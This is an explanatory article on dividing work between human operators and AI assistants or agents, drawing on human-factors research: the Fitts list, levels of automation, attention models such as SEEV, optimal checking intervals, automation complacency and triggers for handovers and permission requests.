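# Allocating functions between human operators and AI assistants

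## What it means to allocate a function to a person or a machine

Function allocation is the division of a job's functions between people and machines. A function is a piece of work that a person or machine must do for the job to succeed, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, finding a shadow on an X-ray or sorting a day's email. Most research on this division comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. The early cases were cockpits, control towers and industrial plants. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of functions a machine could plausibly perform, so the question of how to divide them now also comes up in radiology departments and among programmers.

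### Basic terms

The operator is the person responsible for the outcome of work that a machine partly does. A pilot flying on autopilot is an operator, and so is an office worker who tells an AI system to book a trip. An AI assistant advises or drafts, and a person acts on the result. For example, it drafts a reply to an email, which the person corrects and sends. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. To book a trip, it compares flights, fills in the forms and pays. The same product can be an assistant or an agent, depending on what its user asks for.

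Some allocations stay fixed throughout the work. With a washing machine, the person sorts the laundry and the machine washes it. Others change partway through, and any such change is a reallocation. For example, a driver may let the car control its speed on the motorway and take back control at the exit. A handover is a reallocation in which automation returns a function to the person, as when a car that has been steering itself sounds a chime and the driver has to take the wheel.

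A trigger is the condition that starts a reallocation, a handover or a question to the operator. It can be anything from a fixed time to a measurement of the operator's workload. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to reallocate, as a driver does by pressing the cruise-control button. In adaptive automation, the system decides, as when a car brakes automatically because its sensors register an obstacle and the driver has not reacted. AI systems can also pass single decisions to a person. Deferral is a rule by which an AI system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. In a permission request, an agent asks the operator to approve an action before carrying it out.

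An attention model predicts or prescribes how often and for how long an operator looks at each source of information. An operator is under-attending to a source if they check it less often than a stated standard requires, and over-attending if they check it more often than the standard justifies, at the expense of other work. The standard takes into account how often the source fails and how serious a miss would be. Automation complacency is under-attending to automation because it has seemed reliable.

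### The Fitts list

The best-known answer to the question of who should do what is what later writers called the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). It comes from the third chapter of *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which compares people with the machines of the day in eleven statements. The report set out a research programme for the American board that was planning future air traffic control. Its working group consisted of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University.

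| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and varying a procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
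| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The group used measurements where it had them. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin leveling the aircraft once they could see their instrument panel again, and an automatic pilot would have responded much sooner. The group admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

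Read literally, the list gives each function to whichever side performs it better. Fitts and colleagues added the caveat that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, which has turned out to matter a great deal. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, already counted machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning by computer. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, go further in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Some current systems rival or exceed people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human, and Dickerson and colleagues suggest that a two-column comparison may have no role in future allocation decisions. They reason that when both sides can do a task, the choice has to depend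 on the circumstances.

### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list assigns each function entirely to a person or to a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of ten levels of automation that also covers functions shared between the two. At level one the person makes every choice unaided. At levels two to four the computer lists options and then recommends one. At level five it carries out its chosen action if the person approves. At level six it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, and at level seven it acts first and reports afterwards. At level eight it reports only if the person asks, and at level nine only if its own rules require it. At level ten the computer decides and acts without reference to anyone.

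Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second dimension in 2000. They divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting, and pointed out that each of these four stages can be automated to a different level.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent to repair an online shop that crashes whenever a customer enters a foreign address. In the first stage, the agent acquires information by searching the program's files and reading the error log. It then analyses the information and traces the crash to a line that accepts only five-digit postcodes. Next, it decides whether to drop the check or write a separate rule for each country. Finally, it acts by editing the file, running the tests and publishing the new version. The programmer might let the agent read files without asking, accept a report after each edit, and require it to ask permission before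 changing the live site.

Requiring approval at the fourth stage looks cautious, and it preserves the programmer's authority. But the programmer took no part in the first three stages, and so lacks the understanding to judge the permission request well without repeating some of the reading and analysis.

Researchers often combine the two dimensions into one quantity, the degree of automation. Christopher Wickens, in his part of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, defines a greater degree as more machine authority on the Sheridan and Verplank scale together with automation of later stages. Under this definition, a system clearly ranks above another if it is higher on both dimensions. There is no obvious ranking between an agent that diagnoses faults alone but may change nothing and an agent that changes files only on exact instructions. Jamieson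 and Skraaning, who study plant operators, agree with David Kaber that models of this type may not describe what operators of complex systems do outside the laboratory, and that teamwork and trust also affect the result.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Levels and stages describe the machine's share of the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial process control, examines what is left for the person. She describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and wants to remove the operator from the system. One irony is that designers also make errors, which can become a major source of operating problems. The other is that the operator must still do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. This leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little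 thought to supporting them.

In a highly automated plant, these leftovers are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Monitoring is hard because so little happens. Fitts and colleagues had already reviewed the evidence on long, inactive watches, during which people grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. They concluded that monitoring was among the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert. They recommended that machines instead monitor people and block dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

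Taking over is hard for other reasons. Manual skill decays without practice, so a pilot who always lands automatically gets worse at landing by hand. The operator also needs a current picture of the situation. Fitts and colleagues observed that an air traffic controller cannot decide sensibly in an emergency without having understood the traffic for some time before it began. The cases that reach the operator are also the difficult ones, because the automation handles the rest. Bainbridge therefore concluded that automation can make the hard parts of a task harder by removing the easy parts. As a result, operators of a well-automated plant may need more training than their predecessors did, although they intervene less.

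Bainbridge argued from the nature of the work, and that argument does not establish how large these effects are or whether good design can prevent them. People doubted from the start that humans are poor monitors. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the 1951 report, warned in its foreword that readers might question the claim, and he expected research to decide it.

### The dispute over comparison lists

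Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected comparison lists altogether because such lists assume that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the rest. They argued that the effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker added in 2005 that relying on a computer's strength gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated, rather than cancelling a human weakness.

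The coding agent illustrates the objection. A programmer who hands over the writing of code takes on the work of composing instructions, reading the agent's changes and judging whether a passed test means anything. A designer who had divided up the old job function by function would have missed some of these tasks because they were not part of it. Dekker and Woods therefore wanted designers to ask how people and automation can be made to "get along together" instead of asking who does what.

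De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that the Fitts list leaves out a good deal, including motivation, fatigue, cost and changes of allocation during the work. They defend it as a scientific theory that captures the main regularity in a simple form, not as a procedure for engineers. The regularity is that designers automate what machines do better. They find it in aviation, robotics and cars, where machines mostly collect data and handle routine control while people diagnose and plan. They also object that engineers cannot use theories of human–machine cooperation to decide whether to automate a given function, and that it is hard to think of an observation that would refute those theories. They report that Fitts himself called the effort behind his list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

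The defence holds as an explanation of why designers automate some functions and leave others alone. It does not answer Dekker and Woods's point, because a theory about designers' choices does not predict the work people do afterwards. Dekker and Woods ask about that later work, but their question does not help an engineer with a deadline decide whether the machine or the person should publish the new version of the program.

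### Requirements for a sound allocation

In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) reviewed the literature and problems in actual operations, most of them in aviation, and derived five requirements that any allocation should meet. They did not claim that one allocation is best for every situation.

1. Each person or machine must be capable of each function it receives. Feigh and Pritchett distinguish authority, which belongs to whoever carries out a function, from responsibility, which belongs to whoever answers for the outcome. A machine can hold the first and not the second. Unless the automation has proved safe in all foreseeable conditions, the responsible person has to oversee it, and this adds monitoring that the design may never have mentioned.
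2. Each must be capable of its whole set of functions together. A low average workload can hide sudden peaks, as when air traffic control changes a route and the crew must reprogram the flight computer while also answering the controller and finding new charts.
3. The teamwork that the allocation creates must be manageable. Dividing a job produces extra work in communicating, waiting and interrupting, and automation is poor at sensing whether this is a good moment to interrupt.
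4. The allocation must fit the way the work unfolds over time. If an automatic throttle changes an aircraft's speed while the pilot controls its pitch, the pilot has to compensate, because speed and pitch affect each other.
5. Designers must choose the allocation deliberately and early, before they build the technology. Otherwise the machine gets whatever it can do and the person gets the remainder, which is the situation that Bainbridge described.

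The fourth requirement bears most directly on reallocation. Feigh and Pritchett point out that each change in who does what makes the work less predictable for the person, so a system that reallocates functions needs a good reason for each change. The operator's performance could supply that reason, but Glenn Wilson, in his part of the article by Hancock and colleagues, notes that choosing the moment to help is especially difficult in highly automated work, because an operator who mainly monitors does very little that a system can measure. He proposed estimating the operator's state from brain, heart and eye signals. Where and how often the operator looks is related evidence, and it bears directly on the monitoring that automation leaves to people. This raises the question of whether a model of the operator's attention can be used to decide when the division of work should change.

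## Models of where operators look and how often they should

People see sharply in only a small area, so an operator monitoring several instruments has to look at them in turn, leaving the rest unwatched. A system that reallocates functions according to the operator's attention would need one model to predict where the operator will look and another to specify where the operator should look. If the predictions are reliable, comparing the two would let the system identify instruments the operator is likely to check too rarely.

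### Senders and the sampling theorem

John Senders, who in the 1950s began studying how people monitor instruments, started from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency it contains, in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. By the theorem, a person who takes readings at regular intervals needs at least 2W of them per second to reconstruct the signal. A pointer whose fastest movement repeats every ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz, so an observer has to look at it at least every five seconds.

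Senders proposed that observers look at each instrument at about this rate. In an experiment he published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The pointers moved at random, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, give the result as a straight line:

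glances per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

The slope was fairly close to the predicted 2, and the correlation between bandwidth and glance rate was 0.98 (at 1, every dial would fall exactly on the line).

Senders also ran four experiments in which five high-school students, after at least ten hours of training, watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. The correlation rose to 0.99, but the line was much flatter:

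glances per second = 0.18 + 0.61W

The theorem requires 0.06 glances per second for the slowest dial and 0.96 for the fastest, while this line gives about 0.20 and 0.47. The students therefore looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as necessary, and at the fastest about half as often as they needed to.

One explanation is that observers forget the state of a slow dial and look at it again. Another is that they read the pointer's speed as well as its position, in which case the theorem requires only W readings per second. Reading speed would explain a slope below 2, but not the drop between four dials and six. A heavier total load does not explain the drop either, because the bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both sets of experiments. Senders's theory therefore ranks the dials correctly but gets the rates wrong for six dials.

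The theory also cast doubt on an older interpretation of pilots' eye movements. Fitts and colleagues had studied 40 pilots during landings and concluded that the number of looks at an instrument measures its importance. Designers used the results to move the most-viewed instruments to the middle of the panel. Neville Moray, another monitoring psychologist, later suggested that the pilots might have been looking at whatever moved fastest. Nobody could determine which explanation was right, because Fitts and colleagues had not recorded what the instruments were showing. Anyone watching an operator supervise AI agents faces the same ambiguity, since the operator may look at one agent often because its work is important or only because it produces a lot of output.

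### Deciding when to look again

An observer who followed the theorem strictly would look at fixed intervals, whatever the last look showed. Senders doubted that people do this. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) describes an alternative, conditional sampling, in which the time until the next look depends on the last reading. An observer who sees a pointer close to its limit looks again sooner than one who sees it in mid-range. Senders developed several such models in his doctoral thesis, and *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter) later explained them with computer simulations.

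Senders and colleagues also assumed that a person can attend to only one instrument at a time, so the others must wait. They therefore turned to queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, hoping to calculate how often two instruments would need attention at once and when the total demand would overload one person. They experimentally tested only the simpler theories about how often and how long people look, and advised caution with the rest.

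Jaime Carbonell built a full queueing model of this kind. Looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, so the observer accepts a risk on each of them. Carbonell defined this risk as the loss if the instrument crosses its limit, multiplied by the probability that it will. That probability grows with the time since the last look. The best policy is to look at the instrument with the greatest risk at that moment. This resets its risk to zero while the other risks keep growing.

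Suppose an operator supervises a scheduling agent and a purchasing agent. The chance that the scheduling agent has made an error rises by 2 percentage points a minute, and an error causes a loss of 10 units, so its risk grows by 0.2 units a minute. For the purchasing agent, the chance rises by 0.5 points a minute and the loss is 100 units, so its risk grows by 0.5 units a minute. If the operator checked the scheduling agent ten minutes ago and the purchasing agent three minutes ago, their risks are now 2 and 1.5, so the operator should check the scheduling agent next. A minute after that check, its risk is 0.2 and the purchasing agent's is 2, so the operator should switch. Choosing the agent with the higher current risk ensures that the operator still checks for the less serious errors, which a fixed order of importance would not guarantee.

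In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of automation, modelled how often a supervisor should sample a process, adding the time or effort that each look takes. A reading becomes less useful as the process drifts away from it, so the supervisor should look again once the expected gain from a new reading outweighs that time or effort. Carbonell and his colleagues tested their model in an experiment, though later researchers took little notice of it. Nobody had evaluated Sheridan's model with eye-tracking equipment when Eisma and colleagues reviewed the field in 2018, so it is better evidence of how often supervisors should look than of how often they do.

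### The SEEV model

Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined these ideas with what was known about things that catch the eye. They called their model SEEV after its four terms:

- Salience is how much a source stands out from its background.
- Effort is the amount of eye and head movement it takes to look there.
- Expectancy is how often the operator expects something to happen there, and corresponds to Senders's bandwidth.
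- Value is the importance of noticing what happens, or the cost of missing it.

A common form of the model is

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + (ex·EX) × (v·V)

where P(A) is the probability that the operator looks at area A. The capital letters stand for the four terms, and the lower-case letters are weights that the researcher sets. Salience raises the probability and effort lowers it. Expectancy and value multiply each other, so a source where nothing ever happens gets no attention on that account, however important it would be if something did.

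SEEV predicts how an operator distributes looks over a period of work, but not whether the operator will notice a particular event, such as a warning light that comes on once. Wickens and colleagues extended the model to predict this, calling the extension N-SEEV, where N stands for noticing. N-SEEV simulates the operator's scanning with SEEV, then estimates the chance of noticing the event from its salience and its distance from where the operator is looking.

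Salience and effort explain why people look in the wrong places. A flashing message attracts the eye whether or not it matters, and a screen behind the operator gets few looks even if it matters a great deal. Without these two terms, the model no longer predicts where people will look but prescribes where they should. Each source should get attention in proportion to how often something happens there (expectancy) multiplied by how much it matters (value).

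Suppose an operator supervises three AI agents: one sorts email, one answers customers and one pays invoices. The values use an arbitrary scale on which an event in the email agent's work is worth 1.

| Agent | Events per hour | Value of each | Product | Prescribed share | Operator's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 6 | 1 | 6 | 30% | 60% |
| Customers | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 30% |
| Invoices | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 20% | 10% |

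The operator gives the email agent twice its prescribed share of attention and the other two agents too little. Someone who ignored value and followed only the number of events would give the agents 71%, 24% and 5%. The operator's actual division lies between that and the prescription, as one would expect of a person who knows that invoices matter but keeps being interrupted by the busiest agent.

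These shares depend on the values as much as on the event counts. If each event in the invoice agent's work were worth 30 instead of 10, the agent's prescribed share would rise from 20% to 43%. So a manager and an operator who disagree about the cost of a wrong payment would also disagree about whether the operator is dividing attention properly, even if they had a perfect record of where the operator looked.

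Designers can also use the difference between the two versions of the model. Wickens and Jason McCarley recommended in 2008 that displays make valuable events salient and place frequently needed sources close together. Salience and effort then lead operators to look where they should, based on expectancy and value. In the example, a designer could silence the email agent's notifications and add a prominent alert for any unusual payment.

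### How well the models fit eye movements

Senders worked from film at 12 frames per second and had five observers in each set of experiments. Half a century later, in 2018, Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. The students watched seven 90-second videos. The slope between bandwidth and glance rate matched Senders's 0.61 in the first video they saw and was only slightly higher, at 0.68, in the last.

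The replication also recorded the pointers and the eyes together, which Senders had been unable to do, so it could test conditional sampling. Students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at a dial while its pointer was moving fast. These results rule out sampling at fixed intervals, although people's average sampling rates follow a nearly straight line.

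Effort also affected where students looked. The slope was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the display and 0.44 when they were in opposite corners. In the corner layout, students looked too often at slow dials in the middle. Bandwidth and importance were the same in both layouts, so a model based only on those would not have predicted the difference.

People might look at fast dials because they have learned which dials are busy (expectancy) or because they notice the movement out of the corner of an eye (salience). Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, separated the two by having 33 students do the task both normally and through a circular window that followed their gaze. The window was slightly larger than one dial and hid the other five. The average slope fell from 0.47 with the full view to 0.095 with the window, which means that students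 using the window spread their looks almost evenly over fast and slow dials. The share of threshold crossings they caught fell from 47% to 31%.

Much of what Senders explained by learned expectations thus seems to come from movement that people notice at the edge of their vision. Learning did play some part, since the students looked increasingly at the faster dials during each one-minute trial, even through the window. Eisma and colleagues think that expectations could become stronger with more practice. Each of their videos had a new arrangement of dials, whereas some of Senders's observers practised for up to 30 hours. Even so, an operator whose AI agents run in separate browser tabs sees only one at a time, much as the students did through the window, and so may distribute attention worse than the older experiments suggest.

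Researchers have used SEEV and related models to study pilots, drivers using in-car devices, people working with robotic automation, and clinicians in a simulated intubation and a simulated cardiac arrest. Eisma and colleagues describe SEEV's experimental support as widespread. However, a high correlation does not mean that a model predicts rates accurately. Senders's six-dial results correlate at 0.99 with bandwidth, but the theorem is wrong by a factor of two or three for individual dials. A correlation is enough for a designer who wants to know which instrument people will look at most, but a system that has to judge whether an operator has neglected an instrument needs the predicted rate to be accurate.

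It also needs the model to fit the person at the controls, and the published lines describe averages. In the full-view condition of the 2023 experiment, the slope averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so students doing the same task differed widely in how strongly they favoured the fast dials. A trigger set for the average observer would often be wrong for a particular observer.

*A Closed-Loop Model of Operator Visual Attention, Situation Awareness, and Performance* describes how operators' attention shifts in a simulated lunar landing as control passes from the autopilot to manual flight. Manual control takes up so much attention that the operator looks less at low-priority instruments and becomes less certain of what they show. The model combines SEEV with two models from control engineering, one for estimating the state of the craft and one for steering it. It directs attention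 partly according to how uncertain the operator is about each quantity, an idea that Carbonell and Sheridan had used but that the plain SEEV formula lacks.

The predicted and observed shares of attention differed by at most 3.6% on average for each instrument in the simulator. This is much more informative than a correlation. But the test used data from the same experiment the model was meant to explain, so it does not show how well the model would predict attention in a different task or a new group of people. An error of that size also matters much more for an instrument that takes 5% of someone's attention than for one that takes 40%.

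### The best interval between checks

SEEV can guide how operators divide attention among sources, but not how much supervision the work needs in total. Without the effort term, the formula also does not account for the work of looking. Checking an AI agent usually takes effort, because the operator has to open its work, read it and then find their place again in their previous task.

Suppose that each check costs c, that failures arise at a rate of r per hour and that each failure costs L per hour until the operator finds it. The operator checks every T hours. Checking then costs c/T per hour. A failure can begin at any point between two checks, so on average it runs for half an interval before the operator finds it and costs LT/2. With r failures an hour, the total cost per hour is

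c/T + rLT/2

Longer intervals reduce the cost of checking and increase the cost of failures. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where −c/T² + rL/2 = 0. Solving for T gives

T = √(2c/(rL))

For example, suppose an agent fails once in 40 hours of work, and each failure wastes 20 minutes per hour until someone notices. Then rL = 0.025 × 20 = 0.5. If a check takes one minute, the best interval is √(2/0.5) = 2 hours.

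| Interval between checks | Checking, minutes per hour | Failures, minutes per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | 0.125 | 2.125 |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 hours | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 |

Checking four times too often raises the total exactly as much as checking four times too seldom. Smaller errors have little effect, and an interval of one hour or four hours raises the total only from 1.0 to 1.25. This tolerance is useful because nobody knows r and L precisely. If an operator's estimate of the failure rate is four times too high or too low, the interval is wrong by a factor of two and the total rises by a quarter.

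Because of the square root, the interval between checks grows more slowly than reliability. If the agent became a hundred times more reliable, the operator should check it a tenth as often. The square root also changes how attention should be divided among the three agents in the earlier example. If the values stand for hourly losses and every check takes equally long, the number of checks should be proportional to the square roots of 6, 10 and 4. The shares are then 32%, 42% and 26%, instead of SEEV's 30%, 50% and 20%. The proportional rule ignores the fact that each extra check on the same agent reduces losses by less than the one before, because the delay it shortens is already shorter. By both standards, the operator who gave 60%, 30% and 10% was watching the email agent too much, but the standards differ on how badly the invoice agent was neglected.

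The derivation assumes that a check always finds a failure if there is one. If each check instead has a 50% chance of finding it, independently of earlier checks, the best interval in the example falls from 2 hours to about 1 hour 9 minutes and the cost rises from 1.0 to 1.73. The derivation also assumes that failures are rare enough that two seldom occur in the same interval. In the example, the chance of even one failure in 2 hours is about 5%.

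A failure also has to persist until the operator finds it. If it clears up by itself, checking afterwards prevents no loss. Finally, the operator must be able to undo the failure, so that the loss stops once they find it.

This last assumption fails for many actions that AI agents can take, such as sending a message, deleting the only copy of a file or transferring money to a stranger, because the whole loss occurs at once. If each such error does damage K, the operator loses rK per hour at any checking interval T. Only the effort of checking still depends on T, so the formula gives the smallest total loss when the operator never checks. Periodic checks cannot prevent this kind of loss, so the operator has to check before the action. Doing so is worthwhile if the probability that the action is wrong, multiplied by the damage, exceeds the effort of checking. For example, a one-minute check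 on an action with a 0.5% chance of being wrong is worthwhile if the damage would take more than 200 minutes to repair.

### Complacent, sceptical and well-matched monitoring

The 2-hour interval is the best in the example, but an operator who keeps to it will still discover some failures almost two hours late. If an investigator counts any failure that goes unnoticed for 30 minutes as a miss, this operator will miss three out of four. An operator who checks every half hour will miss none and look like the better monitor, although checking that often wastes more than twice as much time overall.

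Much of the research on automation complacency scores operators on the automation failures they detect. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because someone who samples optimally will also miss some. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacent", writing that it blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor system design. That passage appears in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

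They used this standard to divide monitoring into three kinds: complacent (looking less often than the optimum), sceptical (looking more often) and eutactic (matching the optimum, from the Greek for "well ordered"). In the example, checking every 8 hours is complacent, every 30 minutes is sceptical and every 2 hours is eutactic. The complacent and the sceptical operator lose their employer the same amount of time, 2.125 minutes an hour. Accident investigators are likely to blame only the complacent one, since the time a sceptical operator wastes does not appear in an accident report.

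Bagheri and Jamieson put the proposal into practice in 2004 in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the optimal sampling behaviour for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and then scored how efficiently participants in earlier experiments had divided their attention. The best strategy in that simulation did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the others, which on its own could suggest complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made it worse as their confidence grew, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor overall performance.

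Their optimum did not depend on reliability, whereas the interval derived above becomes longer as failures become rarer. This difference is a serious practical difficulty for Moray and Inagaki's standard. The optimum belongs to a particular task and set of costs, and the same operator can be checking often enough under one reasonable model and too rarely under another. The standard is still better than counting missed failures, because it requires researchers to state the costs they have assumed.

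It also assumes that the operator could have known the failure rate. In a 2012 paper discussed by Aerossurance, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed that instead of labelling people complacent, we ask whether they perceived the risk and, if so, whether they accepted it. In terms of the checking formula, an operator who didn't perceive the risk has underestimated r or L, while one who accepted it has estimated both correctly and still decided to check less often.

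Aerossurance describes a near miss at Bessacarr in England in 2015. A team of railway workers had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running. After lunch they assumed they could do so again, and all of them later agreed that complacency had played a part. Their mistake can also be described as judging how often such walks end badly from a single uneventful one, which is far too little evidence.

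Operators who start using a new AI agent face the same problem. Suppose the agent has worked for 100 hours and thorough checks have found no failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.03 per hour. If each failure wastes 20 minutes of every hour until a check finds it, and a check takes one minute, a rate that high would justify checking about every 1.8 hours. An operator who took the record to mean that the agent never fails would stop checking.

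## Rules for when control should pass or a question be asked

An operator who has stopped checking an agent will not notice that it needs help, and an overloaded operator may be too busy to hand anything over. In adaptive automation, the system starts the reallocation, so it does not rely on the operator to do so, but its trigger can fire at the wrong moment or not at all.

### What can start a reallocation

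*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a progress report for the US Navy, is an early treatment of the subject. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, draws on it and divides the triggers for passing control into critical events, measurements of the operator and models of the operator. The measurements can be of the operator's performance or body. Many systems combine several kinds of trigger.

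A critical-event trigger changes the allocation when a defined event occurs, such as an engine fire or a coding agent's attempt to change a live website. This trigger is the easiest to build because the system only has to detect the event. Under "emergency logic", the automation takes over without approval, while under "executive logic", it prepares everything and waits for approval. The Aegis naval combat system has a mode that follows executive logic, in which the operator still has to press the fire button. It also has an emergency mode in which the ship defends itself, because an attack may leave a person no time to react.

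Critical events are an imperfect guide to workload. Inagaki points out that the same event can burden some operators much more than others. A system that relies on these events may take work from a pilot who was coping well, and it does not help one who is struggling on an uneventful flight.

A performance trigger needs a measure of the operator's performance, such as reaction time, and a limit at which the system steps in. By then performance has already dropped, so the help comes late, and possibly very late if the operator has kept up the measured task by neglecting others. A limit set for the average operator also suits neither someone with spare capacity nor someone already working at full capacity.

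Physiological triggers use signals such as heart rate and pupil size, which a system can record continuously even when the operator is only watching. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, report that a 2003 review judged the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, the most promising of these signals. Such signals can fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the work, and researchers have had to retune the methods of interpreting them for each person. Some operators will also object to wearing sensors all day. Even an accurate reading of high workload does not identify the task causing it, so the reading alone is not enough to determine which task the system should take over.

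A model-based trigger is meant to predict trouble before performance falls. One kind compares the operator's actions with stored scripts to infer what the operator is trying to do. If an action matches neither a script nor a plan that would serve a known goal, the system flags it as a possible error. A pilot who improvises a sound solution could therefore activate the trigger. The attention models described earlier could also act as triggers, but any error in the model would then cause an error in the trigger's timing.

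Combining triggers can correct some of these faults. Feigh and colleagues sort triggers by the source of their information: the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, and the time or place. A system can require signals from two of these sources before it acts, or accept either. Suppose each of two triggers catches 80% of overloads and fires falsely in 10% of normal periods, and their errors are independent. Requiring both catches 64% of overloads with 1% false alarms, while accepting either catches 96% with 19% false alarms. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a stressful but manageable hour could both raise the operator's heart rate and slow their reactions.

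The system also needs a rule for handing a task back to the operator. Feigh and colleagues note that research has concentrated on when to engage automation, although autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have caused accidents. If the system takes over a task when the operator's workload rises above a limit and returns it when workload falls below the same limit, the task can go back and forth, because taking it over lowers the workload and returning it raises the workload again. Setting the limit for returning a task well below the limit for taking it over prevents this.

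### Who has the authority to reallocate

A computer can apply any of these triggers on its own. Inagaki gives two reasons designers hesitate to allow this. First, computers fail, so the operator would have to monitor the reallocation as well as the work. Second, under a widely held principle of human-centred automation, people keep final authority. Against this, William Rouse, who helped develop the idea of adaptive automation in the 1970s, argued that a person with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it.

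Engine failure during take-off is a hard case for the principle. The crew have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and begin braking, and the alert may be false. In a simulated nuclear emergency procedure, Inagaki and two colleagues found that the expected completion time was shortest when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it, but the operator's workload was lowest when the computer acted first and reported afterwards. The choice of authority therefore depends on whether time or workload matters more, even when both have been calculated. Experiments with people have also favoured different choices under different conditions.

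### Weighing an action against a question

Most of these triggers respond to the operator's state or to events. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research started from the consequences of acting. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, illustrated his approach with LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. The program cannot be sure that a user who is reading a message wants a meeting, so it weighs the benefit of helping against the harm of helping when the user does not want it. Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, give the expected utility of acting as

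EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

where p is the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence, and each u is the value of an outcome. The system calculates the same sum for doing nothing and chooses the larger. A patent that Horvitz filed in April 1999 also covers a middle course, in which the system suggests an action and waits for approval.

Suppose the outcomes have these values, in minutes saved or lost:

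| | User wants a meeting | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Book it | +3 | −5 |
| Ask first | +2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The system should do nothing when p is below one third, ask when p is between one third and 0.8, and book when p is above 0.8, because each is the best option in its range.

Now suppose the user is busy, and an interruption takes one more minute of their time. Asking is then worth +1 or −2, and it is no longer the best choice at any value of p. The system should book the meeting whenever p exceeds 0.625, so it now acts alone with less certainty than before. That may be acceptable for a meeting, which the user can cancel, but it is alarming in a system that makes payments.

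LookOut could also wait for a better moment to step in. According to Knowt's study notes, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, it used a message's length to estimate how long the user would want to spend on the message first.

### When the operator may miss the error

These figures assume that users answer correctly, which is reasonable when the question is whether they want a meeting. Answering a permission request is harder because the operator has to spot an error in work they may not have followed.

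Suppose an action is wrong with probability e and a wrong action costs L. Asking costs c, and the operator catches an error with probability d. If the agent proceeds without asking, the expected loss is eL. If it asks, the operator spends c, and the errors they miss still cost e(1 − d)L. Asking therefore pays when

edL > c

The earlier rule for checking irreversible actions is the special case in which the operator catches every error (d = 1). Suppose the chance of an error is e = 0.02, an uncaught error wastes L = 100 minutes, and asking takes c = 1 minute. An operator who reads each request carefully might catch 90% of errors, so asking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 = 1.8 minutes, more than the minute it takes. An operator who approves requests while doing something else might catch 30%, so asking saves only 0.6 minutes, less than it takes. The break-even point is d = 0.5.

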